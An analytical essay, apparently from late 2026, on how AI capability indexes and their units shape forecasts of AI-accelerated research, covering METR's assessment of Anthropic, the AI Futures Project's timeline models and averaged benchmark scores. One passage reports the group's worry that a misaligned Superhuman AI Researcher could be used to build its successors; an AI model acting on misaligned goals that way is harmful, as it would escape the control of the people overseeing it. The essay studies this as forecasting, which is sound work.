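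Anthropic also estimated AI's contribution from an informal Slack poll with 130 responses, in which technical staff put their productivity with Mythos Preview at about four times what it would be without AI. Anthropic reckoned that this less than doubles the overall pace of progress, since testing promising ideas still takes scarce compute, and that doubling the pace would take an uplift roughly ten times as large. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whom Forecasting AI Futures cites, estimated that a fourfold speed-up would already make overall progress about 1.75 times as fast.

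If overall progress (M) rises as a fixed power of productivity (U), so that M = U^β, Greenblatt's pair of numbers gives β ≈ 0.40 and Anthropic's gives β ≈ 0.19. By October, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model were reporting a twelvefold uplift. That makes M about 2.7 with Greenblatt's exponent, which is above the threshold, and about 1.6 with Anthropic's, which is below it. This calculation doesn't use a capability index, but it relies on polls that METR treated as very weak evidence, because staff answered them with little effort and because one person's gain isn't the whole company's.

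By November, METR had concluded that AI probably accounts for most of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's very uncertain guess that AI use accounts for about 80% of the speed-up.

That share matters because the threshold counts only AI's contribution. If 80% of the extra 0.9 comes from AI, then without AI Anthropic would now be progressing at 1.18 times its old pace, and M is 1.9/1.18, or about 1.6. With the same share, M would reach 2 only if the measured ratio were about 2.7, close to the top of METR's interval. But METR found that its interviews and the surveys were consistent with AI use having doubled the pace.

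In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. ETV Bharat quotes METR's judgement that the public version of the August risk report understated the acceleration under way.

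This was the second time METR had accepted Anthropic's conclusion about risk without accepting the argument for it. Reviewing the February risk report, METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found the evidence inadequate. The survey was small, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research well before it could automate research completely.

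Cotra went further than METR's review. In a comment that thezvi quotes, she wrote that, from her reading of the assessment and of Anthropic's policy, the "dramatic acceleration" threshold seems to have been crossed already. Whether she is right depends partly on the baseline. The ratio is just under 2 against Anthropic's pace since March 2024, but it would be much higher against the period in the October 2024 policy, which ended in early 2024. Epoch AI's trend line rose about 8 points a year before April 2024, and 29 is about 3.5 times that, though the comparison is rough because the AECI and the ECI are different indexes. A year at the industry's pace after the 2024 speed-up would be close to a doubling on that earlier baseline, even before crediting AI with speeding up its own development.

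### OpenAI and Anthropic at the same scores

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist has argued that OpenAI's upward break in 2024 and Anthropic's in 2025 reflect the same change, which Anthropic went through a year later. On this view, Anthropic's steeper slope since October 2025 is not a sign that AI has begun to speed up AI research. The earlier change at OpenAI would also explain why METR's ratio drops to 1.4 when all developers are included, since the best models overall had already made the change by October 2025.

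Slopes can't test this without assuming equal units, but dates can. In Epoch AI's public data, these are the dates on which each company first reached three scores:

| ECI score | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | between 20 June and 12 September 2024 | 20 June 2024 | ahead by up to 84 days |
| 142.5 | 17 December 2024 | 22 May 2025 | 156 days |
| 160 | 23 April 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 47 days |

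Anthropic was slightly ahead, then five months behind, then less than two months behind. This matches nostalgebraist's account, in which OpenAI opened a gap with its first reasoning models and Anthropic later closed it.

The crossing times show the same pattern. OpenAI went from 130 to 142.5 in 96 to 180 days, while Anthropic took 336, so Anthropic was between 0.29 and 0.54 times as fast. From 142.5 to 160, Anthropic was 1.28 times as fast. Its speed relative to OpenAI's therefore rose at least 2.4-fold between the two ranges, and no rescaling of the index can change that. Anthropic itself may not have sped up by that much, because OpenAI may have slowed down after a fast start.

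Anthropic took at least about twice as long as OpenAI to go from 130 to 142.5. If points in that range were simply easy to gain, so that the index exaggerated progress there, Anthropic should have gained them quickly too. OpenAI's break in 2024 therefore reflects something that happened at OpenAI, even if its size in points depends on the units.

If Anthropic had only copied OpenAI's change, it would have taken about as long as OpenAI did to cross the upper range. Anthropic was faster, which AI assistance could explain, but it could also be easier to follow a route that a competitor has already shown to work. Because OpenAI's researchers use AI too, comparing the two companies can't reveal a speed-up that both share.

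Judging by public scores, both companies seem to have sped up recently. Anthropic gained 14.3 points in the 411 days from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.1, or 12.7 a year, and at least 15.7 in the 308 days from there to Claude Fable 5, or 18.6 a year. The second rate is about 1.5 times the first, and the comparison uses no unreleased models or internal benchmarks. OpenAI gained about 12 points a year between o1 and GPT-5 and about 16 between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, a ratio of about 1.4. Either a real speed-up across the industry or a scale whose points are easier to gain above 150 would produce this pattern.

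Revenue is an attractive check on an index because dollars have a true zero and equal units, but combined revenue can accelerate even when each company grows at a steady rate. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing at a fairly steady three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic at about tenfold. The total sped up because Anthropic became a larger part of it.

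## The AI Futures Project's forecasts from index points

METR's estimate of a doubled pace most affected people who forecast dates. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario, had expected AI that can replace human AI researchers to arrive around 2029 or 2030. On 10 November 2026, five days after METR's assessment, the group moved that forecast to 2027 and called for a pause in frontier development. It named METR's assessment as the biggest single reason.

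The group's model simulates progress as growth in effective compute, the measure that Anthropic's older threshold also used. To date a milestone, the group needs to know how fast effective compute is growing and how much of it the milestone requires. Nobody can observe the second number, so the group takes a measurable trend, guesses the level at which the milestone would arrive, and extends the trend to that level. It has done this with METR's time horizons, the speed-up that AI gives programmers, and revenue.

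### The required horizon

The AI Futures Project forecasts the arrival of the Automated Coder (AC), the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), its executive director, Daniel Kokotajlo, cut the 80% time horizon he thought an AC needs from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and his colleague Eli Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo's median date for the AC moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

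If the horizon is now h, the requirement is H and the doubling time is d, a plain exponential needs

$$T = d \cdot \log_2 \frac{H}{h}$$

to get there. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at about 4 hours in early 2026. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 9 doublings away. At 4 months each, that takes 36 months, until about April 2029. The old three-year requirement adds another 1.6 doublings, or six months. Cutting the requirement to a third therefore mattered less than changing the doubling time, which saves more than 13 months over the same distance.

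Kokotajlo's median was earlier than April 2029 because a plain exponential ignores the possibilities that AI speeds up the research itself and that the horizon trend is faster than exponential even without that speedup. One reason to expect a faster trend is that an AI able to finish a one-year project alone probably needs few new skills for a two-year one. If, for illustration, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the nine doublings take about 24 months instead of 36, and the horizon becomes infinite after 40. The difference between a one-year and a three-year requirement shrinks from six months to a little over two. If each doubling takes 10% *more* time, the one-year horizon arrives after 54 months. These assumptions put the AC between spring 2028 and autumn 2030, and Epoch AI compared eight curves without being able to determine the shape of the trend.

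The group came to share this view of the method, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) call its weaknesses "huge" in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They don't know what horizon an AC needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and disagreement about the shape of the trend can produce vastly different predictions.

### Coding uplift

Their preferred replacement, introduced in August, is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading AI companies. An uplift of 2 means that a two-day job takes one day. The authors assume that uplift minus one, which is zero when AI gives no help, grows exponentially. The formula is the same as before, with the uplift U in place of the horizon:

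$$T = d \cdot \log_2 \frac{U_{AC} - 1}{U_{now} - 1}$$

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 at the AC. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Changing one input at a time, and counting from mid-August 2026, gives these dates:

| Input changed | AC arrives |
|---|---|
| None (uplift 2, doubling in 5 months, AC at 20) | May 2028 |
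| Present uplift of 1.04, Kokotajlo's rough lower bound | April 2030 |
| Present uplift of 4, from Anthropic's staff survey | September 2027 |
| Doubling in 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| AC at an uplift of 32, the full model's median | September 2028 |

Uplift is a ratio of two working times, so relabelling an index can't change it, but the index still affects the estimated doubling time. In Anthropic's staff surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus one doubled in just under 2 months. The AI Futures Project thought this too fast because Mythos Preview was well above Anthropic's long-term index trend. It therefore dated the model to when the trend would have reached its score, which gave a doubling time of 3.5 months. That date comes from a straight line in AECI points and would move if the points were spaced differently. The uncorrected doubling time would bring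 the AC forward from November to about April 2027. Kokotajlo settled on 5 months, partly out of deference to researchers who had the impression that uplift grows more slowly.

The forecast also depends on which quantity grows exponentially. If uplift itself does, and it is rising as fast today as in Kokotajlo's version, it doubles every 10 months and reaches 20 in May 2029, a year later than in the first row. Assuming that uplift minus one grows exponentially seems more natural, because going from no help to a little help is then a large proportional gain, but surveys covering seven months can do little to confirm that assumption.

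### Tenfold revenue for every 15 points

In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) set revenue aside, partly because it is unclear what level of revenue would indicate artificial general intelligence. By August the authors had guessed a revenue level for the AC. They fitted an exponential curve relating the leading AI developer's annualised revenue to ECI scores and found that revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points.

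That makes each extra point worth about 17% more revenue than the last, so revenue doubles every 4.5 points. METR's time horizon doubled about every 5 points when the ECI came out, so under these two rules revenue rises almost in proportion to task length. This is only weak evidence that value is proportional to task length, because any two quantities that grow exponentially over the same years will show a similar relationship, whatever causes their growth.

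The fit gives index points a meaning in dollars, which doesn't depend on the logistic curve. But it does so only over the scores for which revenue exists. Imagine a company whose revenue is 1 at ECI 145 and 10 at ECI 160, and fit the exponential on each of the three scales used earlier:

| ECI | Exponential in ECI | Exponential in ln(ECI − 120) | Exponential in 2^(ECI/5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 145 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
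| 152.5 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 160 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 175 | 100 | 48 | 1,000,000,000 |

Revenue figures could rule out the last column, which is badly off in the middle of the range and absurd beyond it. It would be hard to use them to choose between the first two columns, which differ by 14% at 152.5 and by a factor of two at 175. The AC is outside the fitted range because no company has one yet.

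The rule also varies by company. OpenAI's revenue grew three- to fourfold a year while its ECI score rose 12 to 16 points a year, which implies only a three- to sixfold rise per 15 points. Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold a year, and its index gains sped up from about 13 points a year to 19. If its revenue growth stayed at tenfold, a later point brought only about two thirds as much growth as an earlier one. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead caution that revenue also depends on how much computing power a company devotes to serving customers and on its margins, and that it may not be an exponential function of the ECI at all. They adjust by judgement, assuming that revenue now grows five- to sevenfold a year.

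### Equal units inside the model

The assumption that matters most here is in a note on how the model converts effective compute (E) into index points:

$$\text{ECI} = a + b \log_{10} E$$

The AI Futures Project chooses a and b so that today's effective compute corresponds to 161 points and its growth to 15 points a year. Every tenfold rise in training compute then adds the same number of points, whether the model starts at 130 or 190.

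Estimating effective compute doesn't by itself require index points to be equal units. An analyst could do it with an ordinal scale, by finding pairs of models with the same score and comparing their training compute. But a formula calibrated at one point on the scale does depend on the spacing between scores. The AI Futures Project writes that effective compute requires some capability metric, and that treating training compute as a single number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught".

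Kokotajlo was struck that horizons, uplift and revenue gave him basically the same date for the AC, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because each method sets only how much effective compute the AC requires. The same simulation then turns that amount into a date, so an error in the growth rate would shift all three dates together. Kokotajlo also chose the parameters for all three methods, though he says he guessed them before seeing the results.

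Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, use a check that depends less on units. They compare reality with the scenario the group published in 2025 and express the result as a pace, where 100% means on schedule. If the scenario takes ten months to get from one level to another and reality takes fifteen, the pace is 67% on any scale. The overall figure was 65% in February, and preliminary data in July raised it to about 75%. But this figure combines unlike quantities, and it depends heavily on how they are combined. Averages over categories of prediction gave 58–66%, while the median over individual predictions was 84%.

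### From twice the pace to 2027

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) started from METR's round figures, a doubled pace with about 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They put the speed-up from AI alone at 1.7, which is 2 divided by the 1.2 that would remain without AI. Making each employee 1.7 times as productive would not be enough to produce this speed-up. On the two exponents in the previous section, each employee would have to become roughly four to sixteen times as productive.

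In August, even Kokotajlo's distribution, the most aggressive of the group's, gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. The authors calculate that the speed-up is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. A time lag normally stays the same when an index is rescaled, but they measure this one at the 1.7 mark, and their only evidence that Anthropic has reached that mark is a ratio of gains in index points.

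Their new milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They estimated its arrival in several ways:

| Method | SAR arrives | Effect of respacing the index |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the recent pace of progress in research taste (skill at choosing what to try) in a straight line | July or September 2027 | Changes the pace |
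| Extending self-reported labour uplift exponentially | mid-2028 | None on the reports |
| Extending the shares of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 | None on the shares |
| Extending the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 | Changes the measured trend itself |
| Tom Davidson's toy model of a software feedback loop | some time in 2027 | Depends on how the user sets the starting pace |
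| The group's full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 | Changes which runs stay in |

Forecasts that don't use index points still depend on the choice of curve. Globaia, a website that charts AI trends, lists the share of Anthropic's research work that Claude led as 1% in March and 26% in August. A straight line through those two values reaches 90% in September 2027, while a logistic curve reaches it in January 2027.

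The fourth method depends most on the choice of units. The authors infer that each recent ECI point must have multiplied uplift by a larger factor than the point before, and they extend the growth in that factor. In effect, they are extrapolating how unequal the points are. Measured in uplift, later points are worth more, which is the opposite of what Anthropic's revenue suggested.

All six authors now expect the SAR in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. According to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, Lifland's median for the SAR moved from about 2030 to 2027.

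The AI Futures Project gets the February date by running its model many times with different parameters, discarding every run that doesn't match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026, and taking the median date of the rest. This filtering raises the speed and also brings the SAR closer, because the surviving runs tend to be those in which AI already has good research taste, matching a median human researcher in the middle case. Adding a requirement that the speed-up be only 1.2-fold in May moves the dates later.

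Filtering on a single value treats the estimate as exact, but METR wouldn't be surprised by an overall pace of 1.3. If the speed-up from AI could only be about 1.2 or about 1.7, with prior chances of 96% and 4%, METR's evidence would have to be 24 times as likely under 1.7 to make the two equally probable. It may be, given what METR saw and couldn't publish. The AI Futures Project would also reply that the surprise is evidence against the August model, and it did look for errors in that model. Either way, a reader who trusted the model in August shouldn't jump straight to February 2027.

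### What a different pace does to the date

The authors' own results table sorts runs of the model by pace, at about 1.25, about 2 and 3 or more. Globaia notes that at the two ends they give only rounded figures, for Kokotajlo's settings alone. A simpler calculation isolates the effect of speed. Take their later straight-line date, September 2027, as the result for a pace of 2. It is ten months after the update, so the SAR is 20 months away at the old pace. Dividing those 20 months by other paces gives:

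| Pace, against 2024–25 | Part due to AI, at 80% | Average worth of a later point that gives this pace | SAR, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 1.19 | 0.66 | March 2028 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.05 | September 2027 |
| 3 | 2.14 | 1.58 | May 2027 |

The third column uses METR's measured ratio of 1.9 to calculate how much a point gained since October 2025 must be worth if an earlier point is worth 1. Two people who accept all of Anthropic's scores would differ by ten months about the SAR if one counted a recent point as two thirds of an earlier one and the other counted it as one and a half. That range is plausible, because METR's own ratio ran from 1.1 to 2.9 as it changed its assumptions about how difficult the test items are, according to the Chinese news report *前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026).

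The disagreement is larger than ten months, because in the full model the pace of progress also indicates how much of the research AI already does. With the 1.7-fold filter, the SAR arrives in February 2027, nearly two years before the end of 2028, the date by which Kokotajlo in August gave it only an even chance of arriving.

The direction of the shift depends on whether the forecaster fixes the target in points, in effective compute or in working time. The calculation above fixes the distance to the SAR in years of old progress, so if points are worth less, the pace is slower and the date is later. If the forecaster had instead defined the SAR as a particular ECI score, points that steadily lose value would make the date earlier, as they did for ECI 170 in the three-model example, because the remaining points would be worth less too.

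### A jump or a loop

On the day of the update, Ben Norman, Joshua Landes and Harry Waterman replied in Scheme to METR's assessment. As Globaia summarises it, they argue that a one-time jump fits the data as well as a feedback loop in which each gain speeds up the next. If the jump came from one bigger training run, and the real speed-up is a factor of 1.2 to 1.5, they expect superintelligence around 2030 instead of 2027.

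METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speed-up. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode on the assessment, adds that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up but can't explain why it has lasted. But most of METR's reasoning for attributing 80% of the speed-up to AI is redacted, and Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. If AI's share were 40% instead, a doubled pace would imply a speed-up from AI of 2/1.6, or 1.25, which is within Scheme's range without changing any index scores.

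The two readings should separate in 2027. If the present pace holds, the year will bring roughly two years of progress at the old rate, while the group's model with a feedback loop gives four to five. At the old 15 AECI points a year, that is about 30 points against 60 to 75. A difference that large would be hard to attribute to uneven spacing of the points, because a steady pace would produce 60 points or more only if a point gained in 2027 were worth at most half as much as one gained in 2026. Uneven spacing could more easily explain a difference between 30 points and 36.

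### The call for a pause

The AI Futures Project concludes that if the SAR is coming in 2027, it is "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow frontier development, ideally through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. One reason it gives is that no company is on track to align a SAR with human intentions, and using a misaligned SAR to build its successors would leave people in an extremely bad position. The other is that China could probably steal the recipe for training the SAR, and perhaps the model itself.

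The AI Futures Project published the forecast quickly because it considered the subject urgent. It expects that the modelling may contain errors, but thinks these are very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. It calls its analysis of why the earlier model failed highly preliminary. The whole calculation depends on METR being right about one company. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic of rapid-takeoff scenarios who thought that the redacted assessment "is missing too much", and METR's Ajeya Cotra agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

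The urgency of the pause involves index points because it depends on the date, but neither reason for the pause involves them. thezvi puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 below 50%, though not far below, and warns that small changes in how fast progress accelerates can move the date dramatically. He still thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than a 2027 SAR would allow, or if it fails when the crucial events come later. Someone who accepts a pace of only 1.25 could agree, since even a one-in-five chance of a SAR next year would be a reason to prepare, but would have much less reason to accept 2027 as the expected date.

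## Averaged scores read as percentages: the AGI Score and the Artificial Analysis index

The AGI Score and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index are both averages of test results, and a model that passes everything scores 100. A score of 57 therefore looks like 57% of the way to a goal, and it's natural to ask when models will reach 100. The ECI has no maximum, so a score of 160 can't be read this way. On the AGI Score, 100 is defined as artificial general intelligence (AGI), whereas on the Artificial Analysis index it is just a perfect result on the tests in the current edition.

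Calling a model "57% of the way" means comparing the gap from 0 to 57 with the gap from 0 to 100, which requires equal units. A rescaling that preserves the order of scores can keep 0 and 100 fixed and put the model anywhere in between. For example, if we square every score and divide by 100, 57 becomes about 32.

### Ten domains at 10% each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from more than a century of studies of how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. Each of the ten domains is worth 10 points, which are divided further within the domain. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, gives 4 points for induction, 2 each for deduction and theory of mind, and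 1 each for planning and for adapting to feedback. GPT-4 earned none of these. GPT-5 earned 7, losing 2 for induction and 1 for adaptation.

The AGI Score is 27% for GPT-4 and 57% for GPT-5. Human graders assign these scores because the paper describes tasks instead of fixing a set of questions, and it predicts that different people will arrive at different totals.

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Straight line reaches 10 |
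|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | January 2028 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | reached |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | reached |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | August 2026 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | October 2032 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | never |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | never |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | March 2029 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | March 2027 |
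| Speed | 3 | 3 | never |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | |

The last column extends a line through each domain's two scores, using the models' release dates in March 2023 and August 2025. If every domain follows its line and stops at 10, the total reaches 77% in October 2032 and stays there. A single line through the two totals reaches 100% in January 2029. The total can keep rising at the old pace only if other domains speed up once reading, writing and mathematics reach 10.

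The word "never" may be too strong, since it rests on two models from one company. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both lose all 4 points for avoiding hallucinations (confident false statements), but Anthropic's Claude models already hallucinated much less than GPT-5 in 2025. A third of the 30-point gain came from images and sound, which GPT-4 could not process when Hendrycks and colleagues scored it. A model can gain these abilities only once, so that part of the increase tells us little about how fast the remaining points will come.

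### Three dates for the end of the scale

GPT-5 came out 877 days after GPT-4. Two scores are enough to fit any curve with two adjustable numbers, so here are three of them:

| Curve through 27% and 57% | Mid-November 2026 | Reaches 95% | End of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant percentage growth (37% a year) | 85% | March 2027 | May 2027 |
| Straight line (12.5 points a year) | 73% | August 2028 | January 2029 |
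| Logistic (odds rise 1.7-fold a year) | 72% | August 2030 | 99% in September 2033 |

The logistic curve never reaches 100%, so the table gives the date for 99%. Each curve is a straight line on a different scale (the logarithm of the score, the score itself, or the logarithm of its odds). The extrapolated date therefore depends on the choice of scale, and here the dates span more than six years.

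A model graded at 73% today would be strong evidence against constant percentage growth, which predicts about 85% by now. It would not distinguish the straight line from the logistic curve, which differ by less than a point today even though their final dates are almost five years apart. One point could easily be a difference between graders. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), which reworks the same domain scores, starts from 58% for GPT-5. In August 2028 the straight line and the logistic curve would still be only about 8 points apart, at roughly 95% and 87%.

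Hendrycks and colleagues don't extrapolate the totals. They list remaining problems, including hallucinations and learning from experience after training, and conclude that a score of 100% was unlikely within the next year. Adam Khoja, a co-author of the paper, gives his own forecast in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025). He estimates a 50% chance that a company will publicly release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a note to a later cross-posting of the essay, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident in those figures.

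Khoja's dates are close to those the straight line and the logistic curve give for 95%, but he reached them by considering what kind of advance is needed in each domain where GPT-5 loses points. The advance could be ordinary engineering, a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models, or a shift as large as the one to transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. On SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8% and GPT-5 scored 70.8%, against a human average of 88.9%, so the essay expects ordinary engineering to close the gap. Only long-term memory storage seems to need a breakthrough.

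That argument does not assume equal units. It forecasts when a model will pass a level, based on judgements about particular abilities. The choice of 95% matters more than it seems to, because a model with no long-term memory can score at most 90%. Passing 95% therefore requires at least half of the memory points, so the forecast depends on the one breakthrough that Khoja and Hiscott consider uncertain. Anyone who doubts the forecast has to argue about memory research rather than the scale.

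The essay's subtitle describes AI as "already halfway to AGI", which is accurate as a count of points but easy to mistake for a statement about time or difficulty. According to the essay, the 10 missing points for memory storage are harder to get than the other 33.

### When the weakest part sets the limit

Hendrycks and colleagues weight the ten domains equally but say other weightings could be reasonable. If long-term memory storage counted for a quarter of the total and the other nine domains shared the rest equally, the same answers would give GPT-4 a score of 22.5% and GPT-5 a score of 47.5%. The straight line through those scores would reach 100% in August 2030 instead of January 2029.

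A deeper problem is that a sum lets strengths offset weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine, whose power depends on its weakest components, and warn that the total "could be misleading" for this reason. A model could score 90% and still forget everything between sessions. They sensibly recommend publishing all ten domain scores alongside the total, although a single figure such as 57% is much easier to quote.

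*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* takes the engine comparison literally and combines the scores in ways that penalize unevenness. One is the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes a root. Scores of 9 and 1 have an ordinary mean of 5 and a geometric mean of 3, while for scores of 4 and 4 both means are 4. The uneven model therefore ranks higher by the ordinary mean and lower by the geometric mean. If any score is zero, the geometric mean is zero, so it would be zero for both GPT-4 and GPT-5 across the ten domain totals in the table.

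The paper also uses geometric means within the domains. GPT-5's 70% in on-the-spot reasoning falls to 19% with a weighted geometric mean and to 5% with an unweighted one. GPT-5's overall score drops from 58% to 24% on the paper's preferred measure, which adjusts for how coherent a model's abilities are. The paper acknowledges that no single number can fully capture general intelligence.

Switching to a geometric mean can change which model ranks first, as well as the totals, because it averages the logarithms of the domain scores rather than the scores themselves. The right average depends on how the abilities combine in use. For a task that needs memory, vision and reasoning together, the geometric mean is more accurate. For a user who wants help with algebra, GPT-5's full marks in mathematics are the relevant score, and neither total is much use.

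### What a point buys on the Artificial Analysis index

The company Artificial Analysis tests language models and combines the results into one number, which it describes as more useful for comparing them than any other metric in existence. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives the weights for version 5.0.1, the edition of November 2026. Knowledge work, coding, science and general ability count for 25% each, and nine tests share those weights. From the weights and the size of each test we can work out how much a model must improve on that test alone to gain one index point:

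| Test | What it consists of | Weight | Improvement worth one index point |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | long office projects | 15% | 133 Elo points |
| AutomationBench-AA | workflows across business software | 5% | 131 of 657 tasks |
| GDP.pdf | questions on long professional documents | 5% | 20 of 100 tasks |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | changes to open-source code | 15% | 9 of 132 tasks |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | tasks on a computer's command line | 10% | 7 of 66 tasks |
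| Terminal-Bench-Science | scientific tasks on the command line | 15% | 5 of 70 tasks |
| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | physics problems | 10% | 4 of 40 problems |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | factual questions | 10% | 300 of 3,000 questions |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | the same questions | 5% | hallucination rate down 20 percentage points |
| HLE-Diamond | difficult questions of knowledge and reasoning | 10% | 100 of 1,000 questions |

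The Artificial Analysis index gives four hard physics problems the same weight as 300 factual questions. That may be a sensible way to summarise a model for a buyer, but the weighting reflects the company's judgment about what matters, not a measured property of the models.

The first row needs an extra step because an Elo rating is not a percentage. As in chess, it comes from comparing competitors in pairs (here, two models' work on the same task), and it has no upper limit. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating, divides by 2,000, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. GPT-5.5 at its medium setting has a rating of 1,000 by definition, so it gets 25% on this test, or 3.75 index points. If the company divided ratings by 2,500 instead, a rating of 2,500 would still score 100%, but GPT-5.5 would get 40%, or 6 index points, for the same work.

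Zero has also lost some of its meaning. A model that knew nothing and declined to answer every factual question would still get all 5 points for non-hallucination. A score of 40 therefore doesn't represent twice as many solved tasks as a score of 20, let alone twice the ability.

A total also hides how uneven its parts are, as it did for the AGI Score. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka lists Mistral Large 4 at 26.0 on version 5.0 of the index, with 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general ability. The June edition weighted the category that has since become knowledge work at 34%, coding and science at 24% each, and general ability at 18%. Applying those weights to the four scores gives 27.2 rather than the listed 26.0.

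### The same models on two editions

Artificial Analysis has issued nine editions of its index in 2026, four of them in September. Some replaced half the tests. Version 4.3.1 only brought in newer AI models as judges for the pairwise comparisons. Version 4.2 added two tests, dropped one and changed the weights. It also raised the time limit for grading a coding test from 60 seconds to 300, because slow but correct programs had been failing.

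The larger changes happen because models start answering nearly all the questions correctly. The Decoder reported that the best score fell from 73 to 50 when version 4.0 replaced version 3.0 in January. A chart of the best score over time that didn't mark the change of version would make AI appear to have lost nearly a third of its intelligence.

If a new edition lowered every score in the same proportion, percentages would survive it. The change from version 4.0 to version 4.1 in June did nothing so regular. Scores on the old edition are available from two third-party copies, MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026) and, for Kimi K2.6, LMLearning's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026). Artificial Analysis (2026) published the scores on the new one:

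| Model | Version 4.0 | Version 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.8's lead on 4.0 | Claude Opus 4.8's lead on 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.4 | 56 | | |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.2 | 55 | 2% | 2% |
| MiniMax M3 | 54.7 | 44 | 12% | 27% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54 | 43 | 14% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.5 | 44 | 19% | 27% |

By the published scores, the claim "Claude Opus 4.8 is 12% more intelligent than MiniMax M3" would have been true in the first week of June and wrong by more than half two weeks later. The gap between GPT-5.5 and MiniMax M3 doubled from 5.5 to 11 points. Anyone using the index to judge how far the open-weight models (the last three in the table, which anybody can download) trail the best closed ones would have seen the gap jump, though nobody had released anything better or worse in the meantime.

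The models' order also changed between versions 4.0 and 4.1. DeepSeek V4 Pro went from about three points behind MiniMax M3 to level with it, and from behind Kimi K2.6 to a point ahead. Part of this could come from the copied scores, since MEO Advisors doesn't state which reasoning setting it lists for DeepSeek, and the new scores are rounded. But Artificial Analysis also replaced several tests with harder or newer ones and raised the weight of agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools, from 25% to 34%. Models that are weaker at such tasks would be expected to fall further.

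A change of edition is therefore worse than a rescaling, because it can also change the rankings and the dates on which records were set. Smaller revisions cause fewer problems. For example, when Artificial Analysis (2026) moved to version 4.1.1 in August, it reported slightly higher scores and largely unchanged rankings.

Version 5 of the index rescored only the newest models, so most models cannot be compared between it and earlier editions. Globaia had used the index since 2023 for its chart of the race between laboratories, and switched to the ECI in November for this reason. The ECI can keep a 2023 model on the chart without new tests, whereas a weighted average needs a result, or an estimate, for every test.

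### Price per point and price at a level

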